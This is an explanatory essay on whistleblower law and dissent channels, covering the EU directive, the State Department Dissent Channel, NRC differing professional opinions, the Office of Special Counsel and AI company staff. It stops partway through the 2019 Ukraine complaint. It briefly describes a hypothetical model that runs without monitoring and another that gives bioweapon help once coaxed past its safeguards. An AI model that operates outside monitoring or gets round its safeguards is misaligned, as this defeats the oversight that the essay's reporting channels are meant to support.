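# Channels that oblige an institution to answer internal dissent, and whistleblowing at AI companies

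## What it takes for an institution to have to answer

Internal dissent is disagreement or concern that people raise about the conduct of the organisation they work for. An engineer who tells a manager that a product launch is premature is dissenting, and so is a diplomat who writes a memo against a war. Most dissent goes to whoever is in charge, who can do as they like with it. Some governments, regulators and companies have built channels that require the recipient to acknowledge a concern, look into it or reply, sometimes by a fixed date.

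Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The definition most scholars use, from Marcia Miceli and Janet Near, covers "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under an employer's control (quoted in Katyal, 2019, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Much dissent falls outside this definition, such as a diplomat's objection that a lawful policy is foolish. Similarly, under the U.S. Code, a federal employee's complaint about a lawful, discretionary policy decision counts as a disclosure only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

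A report that meets a test like this is a protected disclosure. The law shields it because of its content, its recipient and the reporter's belief, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. For federal employees, the test is whether a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion, and the reporter's motive does not matter.

Whistleblower protection covers retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer inflicts on someone for raising a concern. Legislators define retaliation broadly because employers can retaliate in many ways. The federal list includes reassignments, poor performance reviews and orders to undergo psychiatric testing. The European Union's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), adds bad references and industry-wide blacklisting.

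### Permission, protection and the duty to respond

Permission to raise a concern, protection for having raised it, and a duty on the listener to respond are separate, and a worker can have any one without the others. People with a concern are often told they are free to speak up, which by itself gives them only permission.

In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled against twenty Minnesota community college instructors who wanted a guaranteed audience with their employer. The state required public employers to hold official exchanges of views with professional staff, but only through the union where there was one, and these instructors had not joined. They could still write to the college board or speak at its open sessions, as faculty members often did. The court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, held that the rights to speak and petition do not require policymakers "to listen or respond",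 and that the state does not infringe a person's speech when it "simply ignores that person while listening to others". The instructors at least had constitutional rights against their employer. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so someone at a private company needs a statute, a contract or a court-made rule to have even a protected right to speak.

Most whistleblower statutes protect the person who reports. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important existing law for staff at the companies that train the most capable AI models. It bars employers from retaliating against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to a government agency or inside the company. A worker whose employer retaliates anyway can seek compensation. But the section doesn't require a manager to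 answer the report, or even to read it.

A right to updates may not cover the concern an employee originally raised. The US Special Counsel, who investigates reprisals against federal employees, must send someone who alleges retaliation a status report within 90 days of the office's first notice and then at least every 60 days, according to the statute on govinfo. Those reports cover the alleged retaliation, not the danger the employee first reported.

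A response duty obliges the recipient to acknowledge, investigate or answer, but not to change anything. The Minnesota law contained both a response duty and a stronger one. Employers had to "meet and negotiate" on pay and hours, which meant seeking agreement in good faith, but only had to "meet and confer" on matters such as curriculum and budgets, with no obligation to try to agree. Under the European directive, a recipient owes the reporter "feedback", meaning information about what it has done or plans to do, and why. It also owes "follow-up", which can include closing the procedure. An employer that looks into a report, concludes that there was no breach and explains its reasons has complied, even if the reporter finds the reasons absurd.

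A duty to answer is probably worth having, because it means someone has to look at the objection, and the written reasons give a regulator or a court something to test later. A missed deadline is also much easier to prove than a bad judgement.

### Six questions to put to any channel

1. Who receives the concern? A recipient without power over the matter can only pass it along, and one who reports to the person at fault has a motive to bury it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that half of their whistleblowers made their first report to an outside party, and that over 80% did so by their last. They drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample leans towards famous people whose reports got somewhere. Still, research without that bias has found the same drift outwards.
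2. What may people report? Some channels take any disagreement, others only breaches of listed laws. A concern that falls off the list gets no answer and often no protection, however serious it is.
3. By when is an answer due? With no date, the sender cannot tell delay from refusal. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from two groups that campaign on AI oversight, call the belief that nobody will act the primary deterrent to whistleblowing, and want mandatory timelines for that reason. "Primary" may be too strong. In Beri and Baker's cases, distrust that anyone would act, fear of retaliation and social pressure each appeared somewhere between 40% and 80% of the time.
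4. Must anyone investigate? An automatic email can acknowledge a report. Finding out whether the report is true takes staff, access and some willingness to embarrass colleagues.
5. What happens if nobody answers? In many channels, nothing. In others, silence lets the sender go to an outside authority, or to the public, without losing protection.
6. What protects the sender, and which senders? Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in the same 30 cases suffered retaliation, and 43% to 57% damaged their careers. (The ranges reflect cases where the record is incomplete.) Contractors, volunteers and former staff may know as much as employees do and still fall outside a law that covers employees only.

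### An invented example

In this invented case, Mara tests models at an AI company with 900 staff. On 2 March she looks through the logs of a new model that engineers inside the company already use to write and run code. She finds no entries from the monitoring system, which tracks the model's actions and flags dangerous ones. She concludes that the model is running unmonitored. She could be wrong, since the monitoring records might be stored somewhere she can't access.

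Suppose first that Mara emails an executive. Unless company policy says otherwise, he does not have to do anything, and there is no deadline for a reply. He might order a check that afternoon, or forward the email to the manager who switched the monitoring off. Mara's legal protection is also uncertain. If she works in California and reasonably believes that the company is breaking a law, the Labor Code covers her internal report. But testing models is her job, and Ganz and Koch warn that employers can argue that reports made as part of a job, known as "duty speech", are routine work that the law need not protect. (Federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing keep their protection, but under the U.S. Code they must prove that the punishment was a reprisal.) The company also holds the evidence, since the logs and the sent email are on its machines, and Mara would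 lose access to them on the day it dismissed her.

The European directive would set deadlines for answering the same concern, assuming that the company operates in the EU and that running the model unmonitored would breach EU law in an area the directive lists, such as product safety or network security. Employers with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, so Mara uses it on 2 March. The company must acknowledge her report by 9 March. It must give the matter to an impartial person or department, who has to follow it up diligently. It must also keep a record of the report and let only authorised staff know her identity. By 9 June, it must tell her what it has done or intends to do, and on what grounds. "We checked, the monitoring records go to another server, and we have closed the case" would be a lawful answer if the company had checked honestly.

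If Mara hears nothing by 9 June, she can take the report to the national authority, which she could also have done on day one. The authority has seven days to acknowledge receipt and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If no appropriate action follows within that time, the directive protects her if she goes public. A reporter who starts inside the company may therefore wait until September or even December, and the model could run unwatched until then. The directive also protects Mara if she goes public sooner, provided she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

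Finally, suppose that she and forty colleagues publish an open letter asking the company to monitor every model it runs internally. The letter is a public appeal, so it doesn't oblige the company to reply, the regulator to open a file, or legislators to act. It can still put pressure on the company, because customers and recruits may think worse of it and a politician may decide that the subject deserves a hearing. Forty-one signers are also harder to punish than one.

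Publicity sometimes works faster than any formal channel. When the press revealed in 2024 that OpenAI had required departing staff to either promise never to criticise the company or give up their vested equity, OpenAI quickly apologised and promised to drop the terms from future contracts. But this was one concession by one company while people were watching, and as LawAI points out, the law that had allowed such terms did not change.

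The letter also carries more legal risk than the other two routes. Under the directive, Mara would not be protected, because she skipped the required steps, unless one of the exceptions applied. In the United States, Ganz and Koch call legal protection for public disclosures unprecedented and advise legislators against attempting it. That is a little too sweeping, since the federal employees' statute protects "any disclosure" that meets its content test, whoever receives it, unless a law forbids the release or an executive order requires secrecy. But for someone at a private AI company, it is sound to assume that no such protection exists.

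### Contracts and trade secrets

Whatever route Mara takes, she has probably signed an agreement that limits what she can say. A confidentiality or nondisclosure agreement forbids her to share the company's private information. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even with facts that are true and already public. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against whistleblowers, but few people want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Trade secret law applies even if she has signed nothing. Katyal defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has economic value for that reason, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what a tester sees at an AI company would qualify. Companies have a fair interest in this protection, because a law that excused every disclosure would let a rival obtain model designs by hiring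 one engineer. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. The EU directive is more generous to reporters who meet its conditions, and it voids any agreement that waives their rights.

### Dangerous but lawful

The invented example assumed that running the model unmonitored was illegal. Often it would not be, which is the main reason ordinary whistleblower law fits concerns about AI badly. LawAI imagines a company releasing a model even though safety tests showed that, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, it gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. An employee who warns the government has no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release broke some law or regulation. Breaking the company's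 own rules would not be enough. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for the state's governor, that a developer can release a model in plain violation of its published safety policy without violating any law.

Tying whistleblower protection to illegality has some merit, because a judge can check whether a rule exists and whether someone broke it, and in an old industry the worst practices are mostly against the rules already. But AI companies are doing things that no rules cover yet.

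The obvious fix is to protect reports of danger as well, as the federal employees' statute and Illinois law do with their "substantial and specific danger" tests. Even that wording may be too narrow. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the nature and timing of AI risks are very hard to establish in advance and that experts disagree about them, so a worker may struggle to show that a danger is specific. Mara would struggle even more, because the monitoring that would have recorded what the model was doing is missing. The paper cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would lower the chance of a catastrophe. That would cover Mara, but it could also cover many people whose fears are mistaken, and who is protected would depend almost entirely on how "reasonably" is interpreted.

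In a 2024 open letter reported by TechTarget, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient". California has since narrowed this gap in protection with SB 53, which protects certain workers who disclose potential catastrophic risks from AI, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*.

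## Dissent procedures at the US State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Two US government bodies let their staff formally object to decisions they think are wrong, even if those decisions break no law, and promise them an answer. The State Department, which runs US foreign policy, has the Dissent Channel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, has a procedure called the differing professional opinion.

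### The origins of the Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel came out of the Vietnam War. In 1970 more than 50 Foreign Service officers signed a letter to the Secretary of State, William Rogers, opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked it. President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the signers, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Sara Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holly Holzer, who used to oversee the channel. Nobody fired them, and in February 1971 the department told officers in writing that they could submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty".

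The new rule allowed officers to dissent and promised to protect them, but it didn't say who should receive a dissent or what that person should do with it. Even the promise of protection soon looked doubtful. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul in Dhaka, let his staff send a telegram that called the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh genocide and urged Washington to act against them. US policy didn't change, and Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had Blood moved out of Dhaka within months.

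The department issued its first instructions for dissents that November. The chair of the Open Forum, a volunteer association of younger officers, objected that the instructions did not oblige the department to act on a dissent. The Open Forum wanted one office to take charge of the messages, pass them to a small group of senior officials and respond to each recommendation. On 8 April 1972 the department formally created the channel and made the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's in-house strategy office, responsible for acting on the messages. Officers already had a right to speak, and the 1972 change gave the department a duty to respond.

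### Who may write, and when a reply is due

*Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the State Department's rulebook, the Foreign Affairs Manual, opens the dissent procedure to "all U.S. citizen employees" and promises them "serious, high-level review and response". The Foreign Service Journal (2016) printed the same wording. Staff of USAID, the foreign aid agency, could also use the channel, but the foreign nationals who do much of the work in American embassies could not.

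A dissent message must concern a substantive question of foreign policy. In the early years, people also used the channel to complain about management and waste. Berndt and Holzer write that those complaints went elsewhere after the department gained an inspector general in 1986 and Congress passed laws protecting whistleblowers. Officers now report a colleague's theft to a different office from the one that receives their objections to a lawful war.

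The Policy Planning Staff had two working days to acknowledge a dissent message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Nobody has to investigate, and the reply can simply restate the policy. An author who finds the reply late or unconvincing has no further recourse within the channel.

The manual forbids reprisal against an author and threatens offenders with discipline. But this is a department rule with no statute of its own behind it, and diplomatic careers depend on postings and promotions that superiors can withhold without giving a reason. In the early 1980s many officers said they were afraid to use the channel, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *dissent in the foreign service*. Officers had sent only five cables in the previous year, compared with a record 33 in 1977 and an average of almost nine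 a year between 1972 and 2017. Alfred Atherton, then director general of the Foreign Service, answered that the decline might be a sign of success. He could have been right, since most disagreement takes place in memos and meetings, as Berndt and Holzer point out, and probably should. But officers would send few cables whether they were afraid or content.

### Syria, the travel ban and Kabul

Dissent messages are confidential, so outsiders mostly know about the ones that somebody leaked. These may not be representative, because a message that quietly changed a desk officer's mind would never have made the news.

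In a June 2016 memo, 51 diplomats asked for American air strikes on the Syrian government, to push it into serious peace talks. The memo reached the press within days. Secretary of State John Kerry met some of the signers, but President Obama kept to his policy until he left office. The United States struck a Syrian airbase in April 2017, but that was under a new president and after a chemical attack on civilians, so the memo was probably not the reason.

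On 27 January 2017 President Trump suspended entry to the United States for people from seven mostly Muslim countries. Within days, about 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent. While the dissent was still circulating, the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that these officials "should either get with the program or they can go". The manual's ban on reprisal covers the department, where Spicer did not work. No mass dismissals followed. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the order on 3 February, and the lawsuits led the administration to replace it in early March, before a reply to the dissent was due. The Supreme Court upheld a later version in 2018.

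The Kabul cable came closest to serving the channel's purpose. On 13 July 2021, 23 officials at the US embassy warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the department to speed up the evacuation of Afghans who had helped the United States. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, 23 working days later. Under a timetable of 30 to 60 working days, a reply on 24 August, nine days after the city fell, would still have been on time.

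Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the cable sooner than that, by the department's account. Berndt and Holzer quote him telling senators that year, about the channel, that he "factored what I read and heard into my thinking and into my actions". Outsiders couldn't check this, because the department released neither the cable nor the reply. Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, subpoenaed the cable in March 2023. Blinken resisted, arguing that officers would stop writing candidly if Congress could read their messages. McCaul threatened to hold him in contempt, and in May the department let McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat read it with the names removed. Blinken's worry was reasonable, but removing the names dealt with most of it. The department could have done that at the start, instead of 22 months after the embassy sent its warning.

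The channel survived into 2026, at least on paper. A State Department rule on public statements, with text dated 2 January 2026, exempts views sent through "the Department's internal dissent channel" from the usual review. The status of the office that must answer is less clear, because in April 2025 the State Department (2025) marked the manual's entries for the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum as "under review". Staff continued to use the channel. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported that the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, had given an award to ten officers who used it to defend their agency. The award citation describes the decisions they opposed as still threatening American foreign aid, so their dissent had evidently not succeeded.

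### The differing professional opinion, step by step

The NRC's procedure gives an objector much more than a letter back. Under the directive that the NRC (2023) approved in July of that year, employees and contractors can challenge almost any established technical, legal or policy position connected with the agency's mission. Drafts go through a separate "non-concurrence" process, in which a reviewer who disagrees with a document puts the reasons in writing. Fraud and misconduct go to the inspector general. Staff should normally talk to their managers first. If that fails, the 2023 directive sets out these steps:

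1. **Submission.** The objector fills in a form that describes the agency's position, the disagreement, the likely consequences of ignoring it and some alternatives. The agency refuses anonymous forms, but a manager can submit one for somebody who wants to stay unnamed. An official called the Differing Views Program Manager has 10 business days to screen it, and may spend 10 more trying to settle the matter informally.
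2. **Panel.** The agency has another 10 business days to appoint a panel, normally of three experts. The submitter can propose names, and one member should come from that list. The chair cannot be the submitter's boss or boss's boss. As far as possible, nobody who helped to form the disputed position should sit.
3. **Review.** The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the submitter, then studies records, interviews people and reports within 75 business days. It is supposed to ignore the submitter's qualifications and motives.
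4. **Decision.** An office director or regional administrator has 30 business days to send the submitter a decision with reasons, detailed enough for an independent reader to follow. The panel's conclusions do not bind this person.
5. **Appeal.** An employee has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, who is the agency's most senior staff official. The goal for deciding an appeal is 77 business days. Contractors cannot appeal.
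6. **Record.** Once the case closes, the submitter can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without their name. Management has the final say on publication. The agency keeps the file for 30 years.

The time limits before an appeal add up to 135 business days, or a little over six months. They are only goals, and the head of the enforcement office can extend the total. Under a separate provision of the directive, senior managers are to act on any submission that seems to involve an immediate danger to the public.

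The NRC's procedure covers most of what the Dissent Channel leaves open. Someone must investigate, and the objector has a say in who does it and can appeal a bad answer. The weak point is that the head of the office that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision, and can reject a panel report that favours the objector. The objector has to keep carrying out the policy in the meantime.

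The directive makes reprisal subject to discipline and lists several places to report it, including the inspector general and the US Special Counsel. It also cites the Energy Reorganization Act, which lets employees who face reprisal file a whistleblower complaint.

### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon is a nuclear plant with two reactors on the California coast, run by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Each American plant has a "safe shutdown earthquake", the strongest shaking that its vital equipment must be able to survive. In 2011 PG&E sent the NRC a study of the local geology. According to the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion*, the text of the objection Peck later filed, the study concluded that three nearby faults could shake the plant significantly harder than that earthquake.

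NRC staff saw no need to act. Engineers had already checked the plant against a larger offshore fault, the Hosgri, and the staff treated the newly found Shoreline fault as a lesser case. Michael Peck, the agency's senior resident inspector at the plant, thought this was the wrong comparison. The Hosgri evaluation assumed stronger shaking but used more forgiving methods, so passing it did not prove that the equipment would pass the test for the safe shutdown earthquake. He believed PG&E had to meet that test or get its licence amended.

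Peck first objected to an inspection report in 2012, through the non-concurrence process. The form, which the NRC (2014) later sent to a member of Congress, has separate sections for the objector's view, the supervisor's view and the agency's final position. The agency did not change its position. It received his differing professional opinion on 19 July 2013 and accepted the case on 31 July, according to a memo by the program manager, Pedersen, in *Differing Professional Opinion Involving Diablo Canyon Seismic Issues*. Peck wanted both reactors shut down until PG&E had completed a licence amendment.

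The panel found that PG&E didn't need an amendment, because shaking from the Shoreline fault would not exceed the levels already considered in the plant's design and licensing. Peck appealed. On 9 September 2014 the executive director, Mark Satorius, rejected the appeal on the ground that Peck had "narrowly defined the licensing basis", the local newspaper New Times reported. The case had taken almost fourteen months. Under the goals the NRC set in 2023, it would have had about ten and a half months, including the time to file the appeal.

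Peck had asked the agency to make his opinion public, but it remained unpublished until the press revealed it in August 2014, two weeks before the final ruling. The agency published the whole case file soon after the appeal ended, by 11 September, according to an email from Pedersen to Peck that the NRC released.

In a statement of 15 September, *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, Peck (2014) wrote that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. According to a case summary in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, there was no immediate or significant safety issue. The concern was that operating outside the design basis wears away safety margins. Peck thought that the plant was breaking its licence without being in immediate danger, which is nearly the reverse of the problem at AI companies, where conduct may be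 dangerous and still lawful. The procedure could handle either kind of complaint equally easily, because it requires only that an employee disagree with a settled position.

Panels sometimes side with the objector. *Obstruction of Injustice*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, describes two such reports. One panel upheld a complaint that the agency had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia Generating Station. Another examined the Cooper plant in Nebraska, where a 2017 inspection had recorded five violations. An NRC employee argued that these were not violations, and the panel agreed that the agency had no justification for its actions. So staff also use the procedure when they think the regulator has been too harsh.

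### Whether NRC staff trust it

The NRC has reviewed the procedure repeatedly. An early audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, appeared in September 2000. The NRC then rewrote the rules to include recommendations from the auditors and from a special review panel that finished its work in 2002. In June 2018, an internal study examined reprisal and the "chilling effect", the agency's term for a reasonable perception that managers discourage or punish differing views. A year later, the NRC finished a project that collected concerns about its dissent procedures and drafted changes to address the most important and most common ones. The 2023 directive resulted partly from this work.

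The repeated studies suggest that staff did not fully trust the procedure, but also that the agency was not trying to bury dissent. How many people had an objection and kept quiet is much harder to find out. Staff use the two formal procedures about ten times a year or fewer, out of thousands of agency decisions, and this low figure is as ambiguous as Atherton's five cables.

### The faster procedure of 2026

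In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for handling a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, as Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported. The agency was responding to the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, and to an executive order demanding a more efficient NRC. The act told the agency to keep the effect of differing opinions on its schedules in proportion to their importance for safety. Mike King, the executive director for operations, gave another reason: "We don't want to spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important."

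The NRC now ranks each objection with a safety screening tool, checks whether it has dealt with the same issue before, and takes the assigned staff off other work until they finish. Many in the industry had wanted similar changes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) reported on a workshop where former commissioners, managers and staff discussed how to hear differing views without using disproportionate resources.

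Some of these changes clearly help objectors. Fourteen months is a long time to wait if a reactor is unsafe, and staff used to handle dissents on top of their normal jobs. But the 2023 schedule gave the panel alone 75 business days, so a review that ends within 21 can hardly be the same review. The NRC tested the new approach on two cases before launching it and finished them in 7.5 business days on average. Both were non-concurrences, which concern drafts and already had a much shorter timetable. A dispute like Peck's, over which earthquake a licence refers to, would be a better test. The screening tool also makes the agency's preliminary judgement about safety decisive, and in many disputes the objector's point is that the agency has misjudged safety.

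### Do these channels only absorb dissent?

Berndt and Holzer report that critics have long said the Dissent Channel rarely affects policy and mainly lets senior officials boast of their open minds. Another worry is that an official who might have resigned or called a reporter will instead write a memo, get a courteous reply and go back to work, leaving the institution with one fewer opponent. If this is right, guaranteeing a reply could be worse than not guaranteeing one.

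The outcomes above give the critics a good deal of support. The diplomats lost on Bangladesh and Syria, it took judges to stop the travel ban, and Peck lost at every stage. The critics' claim that these channels absorb dissent is weaker. The Syria and travel ban memos were in the press within days, and a document with 1,000 signatures looks more like a way of organising opposition than draining it. The critics have a better example in the NRC's procedure, which kept Peck's objection inside the agency for most of fourteen months.

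One answer from defenders of the channels is that a dissent that fails at the time can still change how officials think about the same problem years later. Berndt and Holzer make this argument, which is plausible, but they offer no case that an outsider could check. Recent messages are classified, and the early ones released in 2018 after a freedom of information request are all at least 35 years old.

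The other answer is that a reasoned reply creates a record that somebody can use later. How useful the record is depends on who can get it, and when. At the State Department, the Kabul cable was of no use to Congress until a committee chairman with subpoena power forced the department to share it. At the NRC, people outside the agency were using Peck's findings while his case was still open. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* refers to a November 2013 report that had already set them out. By January 2014, Lois Capps, who represented the area in Congress, had his 2012 non-concurrence.

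Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, then petitioned the NRC with much the same argument, that treating the Shoreline fault as a lesser case of the Hosgri did not ensure that the plant was safe. The agency twice offered the group a hearing before a review board, but the group sent written submissions instead, which the agency considered, according to the notice of its decision, *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017). The reactors kept running, so the record did not change the decision at Diablo Canyon either. But it let outsiders argue with the NRC's actual reasons, which a conversation between Peck and his supervisor would not have done.

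Members of Congress are now trying to use such records on a larger scale. The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook under the same executive order that helped to shorten its dissent procedure. In a letter of 18 September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the agency for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion on those changes, with management's response to each, and gave it 15 days (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Both are senior members of the minority party and, unlike McCaul, cannot issue a subpoena on their own.

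## The US Special Counsel and inspectors general

The NRC could shorten its deadlines for reviewing a dissent because it had set them itself, and the State Department wrote the Dissent Channel's rules too. For reports of wrongdoing or danger, federal employees have a channel with deadlines that Congress put into law, and its recipient works outside their agency. This is the Office of Special Counsel, which had about 123 staff in 2025. Besides investigating reprisals, it receives reports of the wrongdoing itself, which the law calls disclosures. (It has no connection with the special counsels, such as Robert Mueller, whom the Justice Department appoints to run sensitive criminal investigations.)

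### From a disclosure to the President's desk

Section 1213 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, in the text on govinfo, works like this:

1. A current or former federal employee, or a job applicant, sends the Special Counsel information that they reasonably believe shows lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or abuse, or a specific danger to the public. This is the same test that decides whether the law protects them.
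2. The Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information shows one of these things. Until 2017 the limit was 15 days.
3. If the answer is yes, the Special Counsel must promptly send the information to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back in writing within 60 days. The Special Counsel can agree to a longer period.
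4. The agency head has to sign the report. It must describe the investigation, the evidence, any apparent violations and what the agency has done or plans to do.
5. The whistleblower gets a copy and has 15 days to comment, unless the agency has sent evidence of a crime to the Attorney General, in which case the whistleblower does not see the report.
6. The Special Counsel judges whether the agency's findings appear reasonable, and can ask for a supplementary report.
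7. The report, the whistleblower's comments and any from the Special Counsel go to the President and to the committees of Congress that oversee the agency.

If everyone takes the full time allowed, with no extensions, the whistleblower's comments are due about 120 days after the disclosure. If the agency head misses the deadline, the Special Counsel must send the original information to the President and the committees, with a statement that the agency failed to report. By contrast, a diplomat whose Dissent Channel message went unanswered had nowhere further to take it. But the law sets no fine for a late agency, and the President and Congress don't have to read the report.

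The Special Counsel can order an investigation only on information from federal employees, former employees and applicants. If a contractor's engineer sends the same information, the office may pass it to the agency, which then only has to report "within a reasonable time" what it is doing about it. When the office decides not to act on an employee's disclosure, it must explain why and name other offices that might take it. It must also keep the person's name confidential unless there is an imminent danger to the public or an imminent crime.

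### 2,535 disclosures and 23 referrals

The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, dated May 2026, gives these figures for recent years, each ending on 30 September:

| Fiscal year | Disclosures received | Referred to agency heads | Agency reports sent to President and Congress | Substantiated at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928 | 27 | 74 | 45 |
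| 2023 | 1,237 | 19 | 70 | 44 |
| 2024 | 1,757 | 28 | 43 | 34 |
| 2025 | 2,535 | 23 | 49 | 30 |

Reports often arrive a year or more after the referral, so the 30 cases substantiated in 2025 did not all come from that year's 23 referrals. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gives 27 referrals for 2025 in *Congress must protect whistleblowers after a year of attacks*. By either count, about one disclosure in a hundred led to an order to investigate.

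Many of the disclosures that the Special Counsel did not refer probably didn't merit referral. People send the office personal grievances, duplicates and matters outside its powers, and referral requires a "substantial likelihood" of wrongdoing, a higher bar than the reasonable belief that protects the sender. But disclosures nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025 while referrals stayed between 19 and 28 a year. If referrals depended only on merit, some of the extra 1,600 disclosures should have qualified. I suspect the number of referrals partly reflects how many cases a small office can supervise, though the 2025 surge may also have included a larger share of weak disclosures.

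 The 45-day deadline, at least, holds up well: the office met it in 97% of cases in 2025.

### The agency investigates itself

The accused agency, not the Special Counsel, investigates a disclosure, and it also holds the records. The law lets the agency head choose who investigates, and the head often chooses the department's inspector general, an auditor and investigator who reports to both the head and Congress.

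Agencies often admit fault. They substantiated 30 of the 49 cases reported in 2025, although the Special Counsel had already picked out these cases as likely to be true. In one, the Mine Safety and Health Administration's investigation confirmed its inspectors' disclosure that the agency had listed working mines in the Pacific territories as "abandoned", which spared it from inspecting them. In another, the Agriculture Department confirmed that a research centre in Maryland had broken elevators, no running water in places and fire suppression systems that did not work.

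When an agency clears itself of a whistleblower's allegations, the Special Counsel can publicly disagree but cannot overrule it. A medical officer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) disclosed that understaffing had delayed reviews of pilots' medical certificates, leaving about 1,200 people with certificates they might not have qualified for. The FAA found the allegations unsubstantiated. In a letter to the President on 21 May 2026, the Special Counsel's office called the FAA's conclusion about safety unreasonable, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*. By then the FAA had increased its medical officers from 52 to 78. The whistleblower was reportedly pleased with this remedy, although the FAA had not conceded the allegations.

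The whistleblower's right to comment is the best check on a self-serving report, because someone who worked with the records can point out which ones the investigators ignored. But the whistleblower can't comment until the report exists. When Hampton Dellinger was Special Counsel, his office began publishing a list of agencies that had missed the 60-day deadline for these reports. FEDweek reported that the first list had 39 overdue cases, including eight each at Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. Dellinger said investigations too often took years.

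Employees can also complain directly to an inspector general, who may investigate but generally isn't legally required to. Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department lawyer, complained to the department's inspector general in 2025 that department leaders were misleading courts and had fired him in reprisal. The department denies his claims. *DOJ whistleblower complains to Congress that internal watchdog isn’t doing its job* (Polantz, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the inspector general's office declined to investigate, citing pending litigation, and referred him to a much smaller internal office. His lawyers replied that nearly every such investigation overlaps with some lawsuit.

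Two former contractor employees calculated that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had confirmed 11 of 3,144 retaliation complaints in seven years, or 0.35%, compared with 3% to 8% at other federal watchdogs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, is reviewing how that inspector general treats whistleblowers, according to Newsmax's *GAO Probes DHS Watchdog Over Whistleblower Cases* (2026).

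### Urgent concerns in the intelligence agencies

Intelligence employees mostly deal in secrets, so they need a route to Congress that does not involve a leak. A 1998 law created one for an "urgent concern", which includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. Mere disagreement about policy does not count. The current procedure, in the U.S. Code, has much shorter deadlines than the Special Counsel's:

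- The employee reports in writing to the inspector general and confirms an intention to tell Congress. The inspector general then has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
- If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has 7 calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
- The inspector general must tell the employee about each step within 3 days.
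- If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee can contact the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions from the agency head on how to do it securely.

The procedure is meant to get the complaint to Congress within three weeks, and it requires no investigation beyond judging whether the complaint is credible. Courts cannot review what the inspector general or the agency head does under it.

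### The Ukraine complaint, August to September 2019

In a phone call on 25 July 2019, President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, a likely rival in the next election. An intelligence employee heard about the call from White House officials and filed a complaint on 12 August with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for all the intelligence agencies. At the time, the 14 days ran from receipt, so Atkinson had until 26 August.

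He used all of them, sending the complaint on 26 August to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. He had found it credible despite "some indicia of an arguable political bias" in its author. Maguire had until 2 September to forward it to the committees, and he missed the deadline.

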